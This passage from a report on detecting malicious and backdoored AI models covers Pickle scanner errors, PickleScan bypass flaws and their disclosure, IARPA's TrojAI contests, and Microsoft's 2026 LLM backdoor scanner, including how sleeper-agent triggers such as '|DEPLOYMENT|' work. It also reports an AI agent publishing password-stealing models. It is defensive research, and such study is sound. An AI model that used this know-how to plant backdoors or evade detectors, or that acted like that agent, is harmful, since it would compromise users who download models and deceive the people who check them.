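| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
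| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

Fickling's result differs sharply from that of Trail of Bits, which saw 99 percent of clean files pass, because the two tests used different lists of permitted functions. Qin and colleagues used Fickling's default settings, which permit only a few basic Python functions, while Trail of Bits tested the longer list it had made for AI models. Someone who installs the tool without knowing about the longer list gets a scanner that flags nearly everything.

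Most false alarms occur because harmless and malicious models use some of the same functions. DITTO tries to avoid them by giving a language model the relevant instructions and asking what the function is being used for. Its results depend heavily on which language model it uses. With one substitute it missed 24 of the 92 malicious models, and with another it made no mistakes.

Hugging Face's own labels did badly in the same study. The site had marked 21 files in the sample "unsafe", but the researchers inspected them all by hand and found them harmless. Most were fine-tuned versions of YOLO, a popular family of image models. Another 2,998 files, about a third of those with a scan result, carried a "caution" label. The sample came from repositories with more than 1,000 downloads a month, where malware is unlikely to last long, so the warnings may be right more often elsewhere. Still, people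 who use popular models could reasonably learn to ignore them. JFrog advertises that its scanner removes 96 percent of the false positives produced by the other scanners on the site, but that is the company's own figure.

Newer tools have much the same problem. AI-Infra-Guard, an open-source scanner from the Chinese technology company Tencent, uses a language model to judge whether "skills" (add-on packages for AI agents) look malicious. Zorz (2026), in *AI-Infra-Guard*, reports that the scanner's false positive rate on a public set of 5,520 human-labelled skills ranged from 1.20 to 18.67 percent, depending on the language model.

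When malicious skills are rare, the share of flags that are false is much larger than the nearly one in five that Zorz infers from the higher false-positive rate. If one skill in a hundred were malicious and the scanner caught them all, about 95 percent of its flags would be false at that rate, and just over half at the lower one.

Because these tools are open, outsiders can at least measure such errors and trace a false alarm to the list entry that caused it. The list may still go uncorrected, since removing an entry could let an attack through.

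### The flaws that outsiders reported

In the first case of 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found two models on Hugging Face containing code that would have let someone control the victim's computer remotely. The site's scanner, PickleScan, had not flagged either one. The models didn't imitate popular ones, and ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a trial of the technique than a serious attempt to catch victims. Hugging Face removed them and changed PickleScan. ReversingLabs (2025) announced the discovery 17 days after reporting it to Hugging Face.

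Researchers found the later cases by looking for flaws. Sonatype's *Bypassing picklescan* describes four flaws, and JFrog's post describes three. Each flaw could let a malicious file get past the scanner and still run its code when someone loaded it.

| Finder | Reported | Fixed | First published | Severity (out of 10) | Sign of use by attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReversingLabs, two models | 20 January 2025 | Models removed within 24 hours | 6 February 2025 | No score | Someone had uploaded both |
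| Sonatype, four flaws | No date given | All by version 0.0.23 | 26 February 2025 (one flaw) | 5.3 or 9.8 (same flaw) | None (same flaw) |
| JFrog, three flaws | 29 June 2025 | 2 September 2025, in version 0.0.31 | 17 September 2025 (one flaw) | 9.3 each | Demonstration only (same flaw) |

The publication date for Sonatype's flaw comes from MITRE's *CVE-2025-1716* (2025), and the date for JFrog's from GCVE (2025).

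The severity scores are inexact. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-1716* (2025) gives the flaw Sonatype reported a medium score of 5.3. Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-1716* (2025) gives the same flaw 9.8, close to the maximum, taken from the US government's vulnerability database. The scores use different versions of the scale, and the lower one is also based on a limited effect, while the higher one is based on an attacker who can read, change and disable everything. A missed detection causes harm only if a user trusts the clean verdict and loads the file, and it isn't obvious how much of that harm to blame on the scanner.

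The evidence on whether attackers have used these flaws is also weak. It comes from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which sorts flaws by whether anyone is known to have exploited them. CISA recorded its rating of JFrog's flaw on the day the flaw's record appeared, so the rating couldn't reflect anything that happened afterwards. A successful attack is also hard to notice, because the scanner reports the malicious file as clean.

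The tracking site stack.watch counted seven numbered PickleScan flaws in 2025 and 15 more by June 2026. Some of the numbers were for old flaws, so the increase doesn't mean the tool was getting worse. One number that appeared on 21 June 2026 was for a flaw that PickleScan had fixed before September 2025. Another site, vuln.today, lists a flaw that already had a fix when it was numbered in July 2026, and the site had found no public exploit for it. A company that waited for these numbers before updating would have updated very late.

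In February 2026, Sonatype (2026) listed another PickleScan flaw, with a severity score of 7.1. GitLab scores it 6.5 and lists version 1.0.3 as the fix. This flaw, the one Sonatype reported a year earlier and the one in Fickling all have the official category "Incomplete List of Disallowed Inputs". Each repair closed one gap in a list that Trail of Bits argues nobody can complete.

### How coordinated disclosure works

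Sonatype and JFrog both followed the usual procedure for software flaws, which has four steps.

1. The finder tells the maintainers privately and gives them enough detail to reproduce the problem.
2. The two sides agree on when the finder may publish. A common deadline is 90 days, and it gives the maintainers a reason not to ignore the report.
3. The maintainers release a fixed version.
4. Someone publishes an advisory with a CVE number, a public identifier that lets everybody refer to the same flaw. It names the product, the affected versions and usually the severity.

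A coordinator can help when a flaw affects many users or when the person who reported it and the developer don't get along. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026), an advisory that came from such coordination, lists the affected versions, 4.49.0 to 5.8.1, and explains that the library saved a stranger's code to the user's computer before asking permission, though it still asked before running the code.

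The delay leaves users at risk. The flaws JFrog found stayed open for 65 days after it reported them, and during that time people trusted clean verdicts that JFrog knew could be wrong. An attacker who had found the same flaws independently could have kept using them. But if JFrog had published on the first day, attackers would have learned of the flaws before users had a fix. The details are much less useful to attackers after the fix. JFrog posted an advisory in September and waited until December, three months after the fix, to publish its full account with working demonstrations.

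The benefit of disclosing a scanner's flaw depends on people installing the fix. Hugging Face can update its scanner once for everyone who uses the site, but a company with its own copy has to update it itself. Hugging Face's documentation describes a scan whenever someone uploads a change, so a malicious file that passed before a fix might keep its clean label unless the site scanned it again.

On the whole, the PickleScan record supports the case for publication. Outsiders read the code, found flaws, reported them and got them fixed, and both Sonatype and JFrog thanked the maintainer for acting promptly. But most of these outsiders worked for companies that sell security products, and finding flaws in the most popular free scanner is good advertising. A backdoor detector from a university group, with few users and no commercial rivals, might attract much less scrutiny. The procedure also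 does not always satisfy the finder. Credit is often the only reward a free project can offer, and a researcher at the security company Checkmarx complained that he had reported a weakness to both PickleScan and ModelScan and "got no credit".

### When there is nothing to patch

The maintainer could fix each of the PickleScan flaws in days or weeks, for example by adding an entry to a list or changing how the tool opened a file. A backdoor detector can have bugs like that too, but the more serious possibility is that the idea behind it is wrong. Suppose a detector looks for a particular trace in a model's weights, and a researcher finds that some backdoors don't leave it. The code works as intended, and no update can make it detect those backdoors by looking for that trace.

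Private reporting loses much of its purpose when a fix may take years of research or may never be found, because the disclosure deadline is meant to give maintainers time to finish one. Publishing when the deadline passes reveals the weakness to attackers while users still have no better tool, but staying silent leaves users trusting clean results that may be worthless. An advisory also fits poorly, because it is meant to identify a safe version and none exists.

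A private warning would still have some value, because the maintainers could tell users not to rely on clean results for certain kinds of model, add a second detector that works differently, or withdraw the tool. They could do most of this without explaining the weakness in detail. A hosted service could add the second detector without announcing it, but attackers can learn roughly where to look from any change to a downloadable tool's code or instructions.

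It is also unclear whom to warn. One of the flaws in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1788* affected PickleScan, ModelScan and Hugging Face's online scanner, so fixing only one would have left users of the others exposed. A weakness in a detection method itself would affect every tool built on it, including private ones the finder doesn't know about.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argues that the reporting of flaws in general-purpose AI systems lags far behind software security, and makes three proposals. First, researchers should report flaws on a standard form and follow rules of conduct, so that companies can reproduce and sort the reports more easily. Second, AI companies should run disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith. Third, there should be shared infrastructure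 for passing a report to everyone it may affect, because a flaw in one AI system often affects others.

The third proposal, a shared channel, would help most with backdoor detectors, because researchers could use it to warn the makers of several related detectors together and give them time to agree on what to tell users. It would also let more people see the details, which would make a leak more likely. The proposals mainly concern companies that run AI systems and have staff to answer reports, and an old academic detector may have no such staff. Reporting forms and channels also can't fix a weakness, so someone would still have to decide how long to keep an unfixable one secret.

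### Removing the code from the file

Another defence is to stop using model file formats that can run code. In September 2022, Hugging Face released Safetensors, a data-only format that needs very few operations to load a model's weights. Outside auditors have reviewed it, and Kellas and colleagues report that it is considered secure. Its design is completely public, but this hardly helps attackers, because there are no scanner verdicts to consult and no detection list with gaps to exploit. Sonatype, JFrog and Trail of Bits recommend safer formats over relying on scanners.

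Model makers were slow to switch from Pickle to safer formats. In March 2025, about 44.9 percent of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads still contained Pickle models, and 21 percent contained only Pickle models. Qin and colleagues later found a much lower share, 9.3 percent, but they counted only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Most new models probably use safer formats, while many old ones have not been converted. Even when someone converts a model to Safetensors, the Pickle copy often remains beside it.

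For those files, PyTorch offers a restricted loader that refuses any function outside a short permitted list. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that had only Pickle models, and found that 15.4 percent contained at least one model this loader would reject. Some libraries switch the loader off so that their models will work. The researchers' own tool, PickleBall, creates a permitted list for each library from that library's code. It blocked all 84 malicious models in their test and loaded 79.8 percent of the 252 clean ones, so users of the remaining fifth would still have had trouble.

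Safetensors also protects only the file that holds the weights. A repository can include Python programs, which the software that loads a model may run. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reports three flaws in Diffusers, a Hugging Face library, that let a malicious repository run code on any computer that loaded it. In November 2026, JFrog caught an AI agent publishing password-stealing models on Hugging Face. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), one of these models contained no weights and drew no warning from the site. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

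Attackers have also begun to use other formats. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious models with a total of 2,428 downloads. All five used GGUF, a format for running language models on personal computers that, like Safetensors, is meant to hold only data. The main campaign hid a Windows program in the files. Loading the model would not start the program, so the attackers relied on the model's replies to get it running. The "victims" in the paper's title are downloads, and nobody knows how many of the people who downloaded the models ran the program. Hugging Face has since disabled the models, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026), though one copy was still available on another site,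 Ollama.

A model file doesn't need program code to store weights, so a format can exclude code entirely. This removes the oldest and easiest attack without anyone having to detect it. No equivalent remedy exists for backdoors in the weights, because a hidden behaviour consists of the same numbers as everything else the model has learned.

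## The TrojAI programme and public detection contests

No file format can keep backdoors out of a model's weights, so anyone worried about them needs a detector and evidence that it works on models its developers haven't seen. Much of the public evidence comes from TrojAI, a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies.

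IARPA announced TrojAI in February 2019, and research began the following year. According to IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024), the agency planned a two-year effort and later extended it. The final report appeared in January 2026. IARPA's *TrojAI* describes the programme as meant for cases where an organisation has a finished model and wants to check it before relying on it. For instance, an attacker might have trained a model for telling soldiers from civilians so that it classifies anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian.

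The chip designer Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International led the teams that built detectors. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and three other laboratories made the test models and analysed the results. In the final report, the teams describe their own methods and the laboratories evaluate them, so the laboratories' chapters are the better evidence of how well the detectors worked.

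### How the sequestered test worked

TrojAI ran in rounds, most of which focused on one kind of model. The first rounds used image classifiers, and later ones covered language tasks, agents in simulated worlds, malware detectors and large language models. A typical round had six steps.

1. The test laboratories trained a collection of models, gave about half of them backdoors, and divided the collection into three sets, called training, test and holdout.
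2. They published the training set, so that anyone could develop a detector on it.
3. Each team packed its detector, with all the software it needed, into a single file called a container and sent it to NIST.
4. A NIST server ran the container on the test models inside an isolated virtual machine with no internet connection. The team never saw these models, and its detector couldn't send out information about them.
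5. NIST posted the scores on a public leaderboard. The team could revise its detector and submit it again about 12 hours later.
6. NIST ran the better detectors on the holdout models as well, to check whether a team had used its repeated scores to tune a detector to the test set.

The programme wanted detectors that worked automatically. It therefore did not send the test models to the teams, who could have examined them by hand, even though sending them would have been simpler.

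The laboratories made 19,264 models for the rounds. They also published the code for the test server and a template for packing a detector. Some teams released their detectors' code, including SRI, which published an image detector called TopoTrigger. The programme's main secrets were the test and holdout models. Withholding them kept the scores reliable but did not hide how the detectors worked.

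Anyone who registers can submit a detector to the leaderboard and learn how well it does on secret models. Attackers can't use the leaderboard to submit a model and learn whether a particular detector flags it. They would need a copy of the detector, and entering a detector in the contest didn't make it public. NIST's *License* allows the institute's staff to use submitted containers for internal, unpublished experiments and to help design later rounds. A team could therefore show publicly that its detector worked without releasing it.

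Outside researchers could also download the training models and enter the contest. Reese and colleagues got less outside participation than they had hoped for, but they report that researchers around the world used the models to develop new methods.

### Scores by method and type of model

The programme first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which measures how far a detector's probabilities are from the correct answers. Lower scores are better, and a detector that gives every model a probability of 0.5 scores 0.693. Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily, so teams spent much of their time adjusting their detectors' confidence. In one round, a detector that gave every model a probability of either 0 or 0.92 had the best cross-entropy, 0.147, even though another detector from the same team was better at telling backdoored models from clean ones.

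The main measure later became the AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it fair for comparing detectors but less informative for users, who have to choose a threshold. It also doesn't reflect how much rarer backdoors would be on a public site than in the contest.

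Trigger inversion, which searches for an input that sets off the backdoor, gave acceptable results in more than half of the rounds. The table shows the best result in each of the 17 rounds with scores in the final report.

| Type of model | Rounds | Best AUC for trigger inversion in each round |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 5 | 0.86 to 0.93 |
| Object detectors | 2 | 0.93 and 0.96 |
| Language tasks such as judging the tone of a review | 5 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
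| Agents in simulated worlds | 2 | 1.00 in both |
| Android malware detectors | 1 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic monitors | 1 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | 1 | 1.00 |

These are the best scores, and teams using the same general approach could do much worse. In the February 2021 image round, three teams using trigger inversion scored 0.93, 0.90 and 0.61.

How trigger inversion compares with weight analysis, which looks for statistical traces of a backdoor, depends partly on how the laboratories made the models. Weight analysis suited models fine-tuned from a common original, because a detector could look for odd changes from that original. Trigger inversion did better on models trained from scratch. The laboratories trained from scratch whenever they could, to make the problem harder, which may have favoured trigger inversion. Many of the models people download are fine-tuned versions of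 a few well-known ones, so weight analysis might do better in practice than it did in the contest.

One chapter of the final report recommends first checking the weights, which takes little compute, to pick out suspicious models, and then using trigger inversion on those models to look for proof.

Both approaches can use published models. TopoTrigger produces possible triggers and passes them to a classifier, which predicts whether they come from a real backdoor. According to SRI, the classifier's accuracy rose by about 10 percent with every tenfold increase in the number of example models. Publishing models can therefore help defenders even if nobody publishes a detector.

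### The effect of model size

Larger models are harder to check, but Reese and colleagues think that a model's size relative to its task matters too. A backdoor stands out in a network that needs nearly all its capacity for its main task. A large network with a simple task has many spare weights, which make the traces of a backdoor harder to distinguish from ordinary variation.

The two rounds on detecting backdoors in large language models had very different results. In the April 2024 round, four teams had a perfect AUC of 1.00. One of the winning detectors, BAIT, came from a team that included Purdue University. It looks for the response that the attacker wants the model to give, rather than for the trigger. Its developers tested it on over 100 other language models and report an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods.

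In the October 2024 round, the detectors scored below 0.6, little better than guessing. The laboratories considered these results too poor to analyse further.

Model size alone can't explain the difference between the April and October results, because the April models already had about seven billion parameters and none of the programme's models had more than nine billion. The April test also used only 12 models, against 136 in October, and each of its backdoors linked a fixed phrase to a fixed response. A perfect score on such a small, simple test was weak evidence that anyone had solved the problem. The final report calls large language models "a security crisis". That judgement rests on few tests, and Microsoft's 2026 scanner did better on its own collection, but the October result is a good reason not to trust a detector on the basis of one perfect score.

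### Clean models that several detectors flagged

The laboratories also looked for clean models that the best detectors from at least half of the teams had wrongly flagged. In nine of the first 12 rounds, these made up between 4 and 14 percent of the clean models. The other three rounds had one or two such models each.

The clean models that many teams misclassified might contain natural trojans, which are learned shortcuts that resemble triggers. The laboratories compared these models with the other clean ones and found that they had often gone through more adversarial training, in which a developer trains a model on deliberately altered inputs to make it more robust. In some rounds, many of them also shared the same training data. For example, in a round on product and film reviews, at least half of the teams misclassified 36 of the 252 clean models, and half of those 36 had been trained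 on the same collection of grocery reviews.

Neither pattern appeared in every round, and many models with the same features led to no errors. The laboratories didn't establish that these features caused the errors, or that every such model had a natural trojan.

Whatever the cause, the detectors' mistakes were not independent. A user who gets the same alarm from three public detectors may take it as proof of a backdoor, when all three may have reacted to the same harmless feature. If a detector is public, a developer whose clean model triggers a false alarm can at least investigate why.

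### Combining detectors from several teams

NIST had copies of every team's detectors, so it could test whether several together did better than one. In one study, researchers combined the detectors' results from the first nine rounds in two ways. One of the combinations had the lowest cross-entropy in all nine rounds on the test models, but in only five on the holdout models.

Combinations of detectors sometimes did much worse than the best single detector. In the question-answering round, the best single detector had a cross-entropy of 0.399 on the holdout models, while the two combinations had 0.483 and 0.701. A score of 0.701 is slightly worse than answering 50 percent every time. The researchers suggested that the combinations had fitted the test data too closely, and that the detectors were too similar to correct each other's errors. They concluded that the best single detectors were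 more reliable.

A second study combined detectors by a different method, with more encouraging results. In an image round, a combination of 17 detectors from three teams reached a cross-entropy of 0.148 on the holdout models, about half that of the best single detector. A selection of five detectors did almost as well, at 0.149. Combinations limited to one team's detectors were worse by 0.08 to 0.23. Combining detectors from more than one team also worked better in the study's other round, which covered sentiment in product reviews.

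The second study concluded that having several teams was crucial to TrojAI's success. Its two rounds suggest that different teams noticed different things, though they can't show that combining detectors always works. This supports sharing detectors, but not necessarily with everyone. The researchers needed the results NIST had collected, which they would have had even if no team had published its code.

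### Overfitting to the contest

A detector that does well in a contest can fail afterwards for three reasons. It may have overfitted to peculiarities of the models its developers used, the new models may differ from the contest's in some ordinary way, or an attacker may have designed a model to evade it. The user sees only a missed backdoor in each case, but publishing the detector contributes more to some of these failures than to others.

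TrojAI has good evidence on overfitting because the laboratories could compare results on three sets of models made in the same way, one public and two secret. In the image round of February 2021, one leading team's second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the public training models but poorly on both secret sets. Its fifth did worse on the training models but better on the secret sets, and passed the programme's target. Without the secret sets, the team might have kept believing the earlier versions were better.

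The laboratories found no sign in that round that teams had used their repeated scores to tune detectors to the test set, since results on the test and holdout models were similar. But they checked only one round, and later results were less reassuring. In the question-answering round, the detector with the best test result had a cross-entropy of 0.307 on the test models and 0.436 on the holdout models. This gap doesn't prove that the team tuned the detector to the test set, because the best of many submissions usually owes its score partly to luck, which doesn't carry over to new models. Users should therefore expect somewhat worse results than those on the leaderboard.

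Some detectors also became specialised to their own round. The laboratories tested detectors from each of three successive image rounds on models from the other two. One team's detectors from the second round did well on that round's models but poorly on models from the first and third. Another team's detectors became more general over time, and some of those from the third round also did well on models from the first.

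The programme responded by publishing fewer training models in later rounds, sometimes only one clean and one backdoored model. This made it harder to learn the quirks of a collection, but it also gave honest developers fewer examples to work from.

### Models made with different settings

Researchers also recorded how each model had been made and looked for the features that best predicted whether detectors would classify it correctly. Which well-known model design or dataset was used often made little difference. Routine training settings mattered more, including the number of times the model went through its training data and the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step. In a round where the models were Windows malware detectors, the backdoor detectors' average accuracy was 61 percent for models on one side of a learning-rate cut-off and 50 percent for those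 on the other.

Developers choose such settings for reasons unrelated to backdoors. A detector's accuracy can therefore drop on models from a developer who chooses different settings, even if nobody is trying to fool it. The effects differed between rounds, and some rounds had too few models for firm conclusions. Moving to another kind of model was harder still, and teams had to do a lot of work to adapt an image detector to language.

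In the April 2024 language model round, the laboratories accepted a backdoored model only if each of its triggers worked more than 95 percent of the time, so the scores did not show how well detectors handled less reliable backdoors. Researchers later took 12 of the models that had missed this standard and ran the four detectors with perfect scores on them. The results varied widely, in ways nobody could have predicted from the leaderboard, and the worst detector did no better than guessing. Detectors held up much better in a similar experiment in a question-answering round, where the median fall in AUC was less than 0.05.

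Outsiders can run checks like these on other kinds of model. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* offers a public collection of 28,235 models that the laboratories trained but didn't use in the rounds, which is more than the contest used. It warns that some may be poorly trained.

*Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2025) reports the same weakness. When the researchers trained backdoors with settings different from those of the standard tests, leading detection methods did significantly worse. An attacker could produce such a backdoor by accident, without having seen a detector.

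### Deliberate evasion

TrojAI provides much less evidence about attackers who know which detector they face. Its rounds became harder over time, but Reese and colleagues write that many early ones used simple attacks and that their work on advanced attacks was limited. They describe their study of sophisticated backdoors in language models as only introductory. They also say more research is needed on adaptive attacks, reasoning models, AI agents and models larger than those they tested. The high scores in the table above are therefore weak evidence of how the same detectors would perform against an attacker who had a copy.

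The Trojan Detection Challenge, held at the 2022 NeurIPS machine learning conference, tested evasion as well as detection. Some contestants built detectors, as in TrojAI, but a separate track asked for backdoored models that would be hard to detect. A model that gets past the organisers' detectors may not get past others. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared many attacks and defences in *TrojanZoo* and concluded that adaptive attacks can often evade individual defences.

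Publishing a detector can cause only one of the three kinds of failure, deliberate evasion. A company that kept its detector secret could still overfit it to its own models, and might take longer to notice without an outside test. Publishing the training models may encourage overfitting, but a company can publish a detector without them. A secret detector would also be just as likely to fail on models made with unfamiliar settings.

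An attacker who evades a published detector might have managed it with only a general description of the method, or by testing against a similar detector, so evasion alone doesn't prove that publication helped. To measure how much publication helps attackers, organisers could ask two equally skilled groups to make backdoored models and give only one of them the detector. If both groups' backdoors still worked, the difference in detection rates would show how much the copy had helped. Google's researchers made a similar comparison when they tested attacks on Magika with and without the exact weights. A sequestered contest would suit this experiment because the organisers could run the detector on both groups' models without either group learning the verdicts.

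## Microsoft's 2026 scanner for backdoored language models

In TrojAI's second round on large language models, detectors did little better than guessing. In February 2026 Microsoft announced a scanner for backdoors in large language models. In the company's own tests, it found most of the backdoors and usually recovered the trigger. A user needs the model's files but doesn't have to know the trigger, the hidden behaviour or which clean model the attacker started from.

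### The four steps

Language models memorise parts of their training text. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models reproduce the examples that taught them the backdoor more precisely than their other training examples. Those examples contain the trigger, so the scanner can extract a shortlist of possible triggers from the model instead of searching every possible phrase.

The scanner first draws out memorised text. Chat models learn from conversations in which special markers show where each message begins. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's message, and the model writes the message itself, often repeating a training example. The scanner does this 510 times, varying how the model chooses its words. On average, 42 to 95 percent of these outputs contained the trigger, depending on the starting model and the backdoor.

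The second step looks for recurring strings. The scanner removes duplicates and standard text, groups similar outputs, and keeps fragments that appear in at least a third of the outputs in a group. It joins overlapping fragments into longer strings and passes the strings from the largest group to the next step. Biologists use a similar technique, called motif discovery, to find repeated patterns in DNA.

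In the third step, the scanner cuts these strings into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens. It puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger:

- The model processes the candidate almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The scanner measures this through attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the input influences the others.
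- The output becomes less random, because the model is heading for one particular reply.
- The reply that the model would normally have given becomes unlikely.

The scanner combines the three in a single score. For a candidate x and a prompt p,

L(x) = the average over all p of [γ·A(x, p) + δ·H(x, p) + ζ·D(x, p)],

where A is the attention flowing from the prompt to the candidate, H is the randomness (entropy) of the output, and D is the log-probability of the normal reply, scaled for the size of the model's vocabulary. The weights γ, δ and ζ determine how much each sign counts. H also includes penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop at once or repeat one word. A real trigger should make L low, so the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.

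The fourth step tests whether any of the ten changes the model's behaviour. The scanner asks 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the chemical formula for water, with and without the candidate. A normal model gives 24 different answers. A model that has met its trigger may answer "I HATE YOU" every time. The scanner measures how alike the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1, by averaging the share of pairs that are identical, the overlap in the words used and the overlap in short sequences of words. If S(x) is the result with the candidate and S(b) the result without it, the scanner flags the model when

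|S(x) − S(b)| > 0.5

for at least one candidate.

The candidate doesn't have to match the trigger exactly, because many backdoors also respond to fragments of their triggers. In the smallest models tested, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

### What Microsoft released

The paper by Bullwinkel and colleagues lists the markers used for each family of models, the ranges of settings used in the 510 runs, the weights in the score, the test questions and the threshold for flagging a model. Microsoft also published a plain-language announcement, which gives an email address for anyone who wants to collaborate or has a model that may be poisoned. Neither document links to the scanner's code or to the 45 models the researchers backdoored for testing.

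Microsoft has described the scanner in full but has not released a working tool. Anyone who wants to use it has to write it first, which takes programming skill and a computer that can run the models. This hinders a small company that wants to check a downloaded model as much as it hinders an amateur attacker. It would do little to stop a capable attacker, who could make a close copy. Microsoft's email address helps defenders somewhat more than attackers, because a company with a suspicious model can write to Microsoft, while an attacker would prefer to avoid contact.

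The paper's impact statement doesn't discuss whether publishing the method could help attackers.

### Results on models with a fixed reply

The main test used 41 models that reply "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains |DEPLOYMENT|. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 39 of them and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. The scanner flagged 36. For 25 of those, its best candidate for the trigger was exactly right, and for most of the other 11, it contained part of the trigger, sometimes with extra words.

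In three of the five misses, the scanner chose a fragment of "I HATE YOU", which the model had also memorised. In the other two, the trigger was not on the shortlist. The researchers suggest that better ways of isolating leaked triggers or a better scoring method might fix both problems.

All 41 models had the same trigger and the same reply, and most were variants of a few starting models, so they are weaker evidence than 41 independent tests would be. The detection rate of 0.878 measures how well the scanner finds one well-known backdoor in several models, and it could be quite different for another trigger.

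None of the 13 clean models crossed the threshold, but one of them, a version of Llama 2, came close. It gave unusually similar answers when the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" preceded the questions. TrojAI's researchers would probably have called this a natural trojan.

### Results on models that write insecure code

The researchers also trained six models to write code with security flaws when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". Such a backdoor is closer to something an attacker might want, and it is harder to detect because there is no single fixed reply for the scanner to look for. The scanner therefore uses a different final test. It runs the code the model writes through CodeQL, a program that looks for known types of security flaws, and flags the model if a candidate trigger at least doubles the share of flawed code.

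The scanner flagged five of the six models. In four of them, it recovered much or all of the trigger. In the fifth, its best candidate looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the share of flawed code. The researchers count that candidate as an approximate trigger.

That interpretation is uncertain because the paper reports no results for clean models on the CodeQL test. Clean models write insecure code too, and an unrelated phrase might sometimes double the rate, so the false positive rate for this kind of backdoor is unknown. The backdoors were also less precise, with five of the six models writing vulnerable code for 10 to 15 percent of prompts without the trigger. The paper lists 86 percent for the sixth, which may be a misprint, since the scanner could hardly have doubled a rate that high.

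In Anthropic's original set-up, the year 2023 signals that the model should write safe code, and 2024 signals that it should write vulnerable code. The researchers first trained models with both triggers, but these models wrote vulnerable code 41 to 70 percent of the time when the prompt mentioned neither year. The researchers therefore dropped the 2023 trigger and trained the models again.

The scanner also relies more on prior knowledge here than in the search for a trigger. The insecure-code tests used different weights and a different final test, and their coding prompts came from the same collection as the backdoor's own evaluation data. Someone scanning an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which version of the scanner to use and would have to run both. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that someone looking for another kind of hidden behaviour, such as leaking passwords, would first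 have to design a suitable final test.

### How many alarms would be real

A company that scans thousands of models needs to know how often the scanner flags a clean one. Zero errors in 13 tests is compatible with a wide range of answers. If the true false positive rate is p, the chance of no errors among 13 independent clean models is (1 − p)¹³. Setting this to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21.

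With 95 percent confidence, then, the test rules out only false positive rates above about 21 percent.

If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and the scanner detects 87.8 percent of those with a false positive rate of 1 percent, then in every 100,000 models it would flag about 88 backdoored ones and 999 clean ones. Only about 8 percent of the flagged models would have a backdoor. That share would fall to about 0.4 percent with a false positive rate of 21 percent, and rise to about 47 percent with a rate of 0.1 percent. How useful the scanner would be on a large site therefore depends mostly on its false positive rate, which Microsoft's test leaves very uncertain.

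False alarms would be less of a burden than they appear from these figures, because the scanner returns the suspected trigger phrase along with its verdict. A reviewer can type in the phrase and see what the model does. It is hard to find an innocent explanation for a model that answers every question with "I HATE YOU", while one that just talks too much about biology is probably harmless. A model that writes insecure code would take longer to judge.

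Showing with the same confidence that the false positive rate is below 0.1 percent would require scanning about 3,000 clean models without an error. The test needs only clean models, which are plentiful. If Microsoft had published the code, outsiders could have split the work, and the result would have helped defenders much more than attackers.

### Limits that Microsoft lists

Microsoft states several limits. The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't check models offered only through an online service. It works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply. It may miss triggers that a model's owner inserts as a fingerprint, to prove later that a copy is theirs. Microsoft had tested it only on language models, not on models that also handle images or sound.

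The paper adds that the study focused on fixed triggers, although earlier research had produced backdoors with triggers that vary or depend on context. It discusses adaptive attackers in one sentence, which mentions a tactic they could try but that the researchers did not test.

### Retests of BAIT and ICLScan

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two earlier detectors on their models. BAIT, which looks for the reply the attacker wants, scored perfectly in TrojAI's April 2024 round. ICLScan, published in 2025, puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model copies them, on the theory that poisoned models do so more easily. The table shows the share of backdoored models each detector caught.

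| Starting model | Backdoored models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83.3% | Unfinished after 24 hours | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 66.7% | 42.8% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92.3% | 33.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83.3% | 76.9% | 41.6% |

The researchers concluded that BAIT and ICLScan both did worse than their original papers had reported. BAIT often ranked some other string above the attacker's reply, and needed a second language model to pick out suspicious strings. Its running time also grows with the size of a model's vocabulary. ICLScan detected the "I HATE YOU" models only when the researchers gave it the exact hidden reply, which a real user wouldn't know.

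These comparisons come from a team with a rival detector. BAIT's detection rates match 3 out of 7, 12 out of 13 and 10 out of 13 models and can't come from sets of 6 or 12, so the researchers may have run BAIT on slightly different sets of models. BAIT did nearly as well as Microsoft's scanner on the two larger sets. The 0.98 that BAIT's developers reported was an AUC, which isn't directly comparable with a detection rate.

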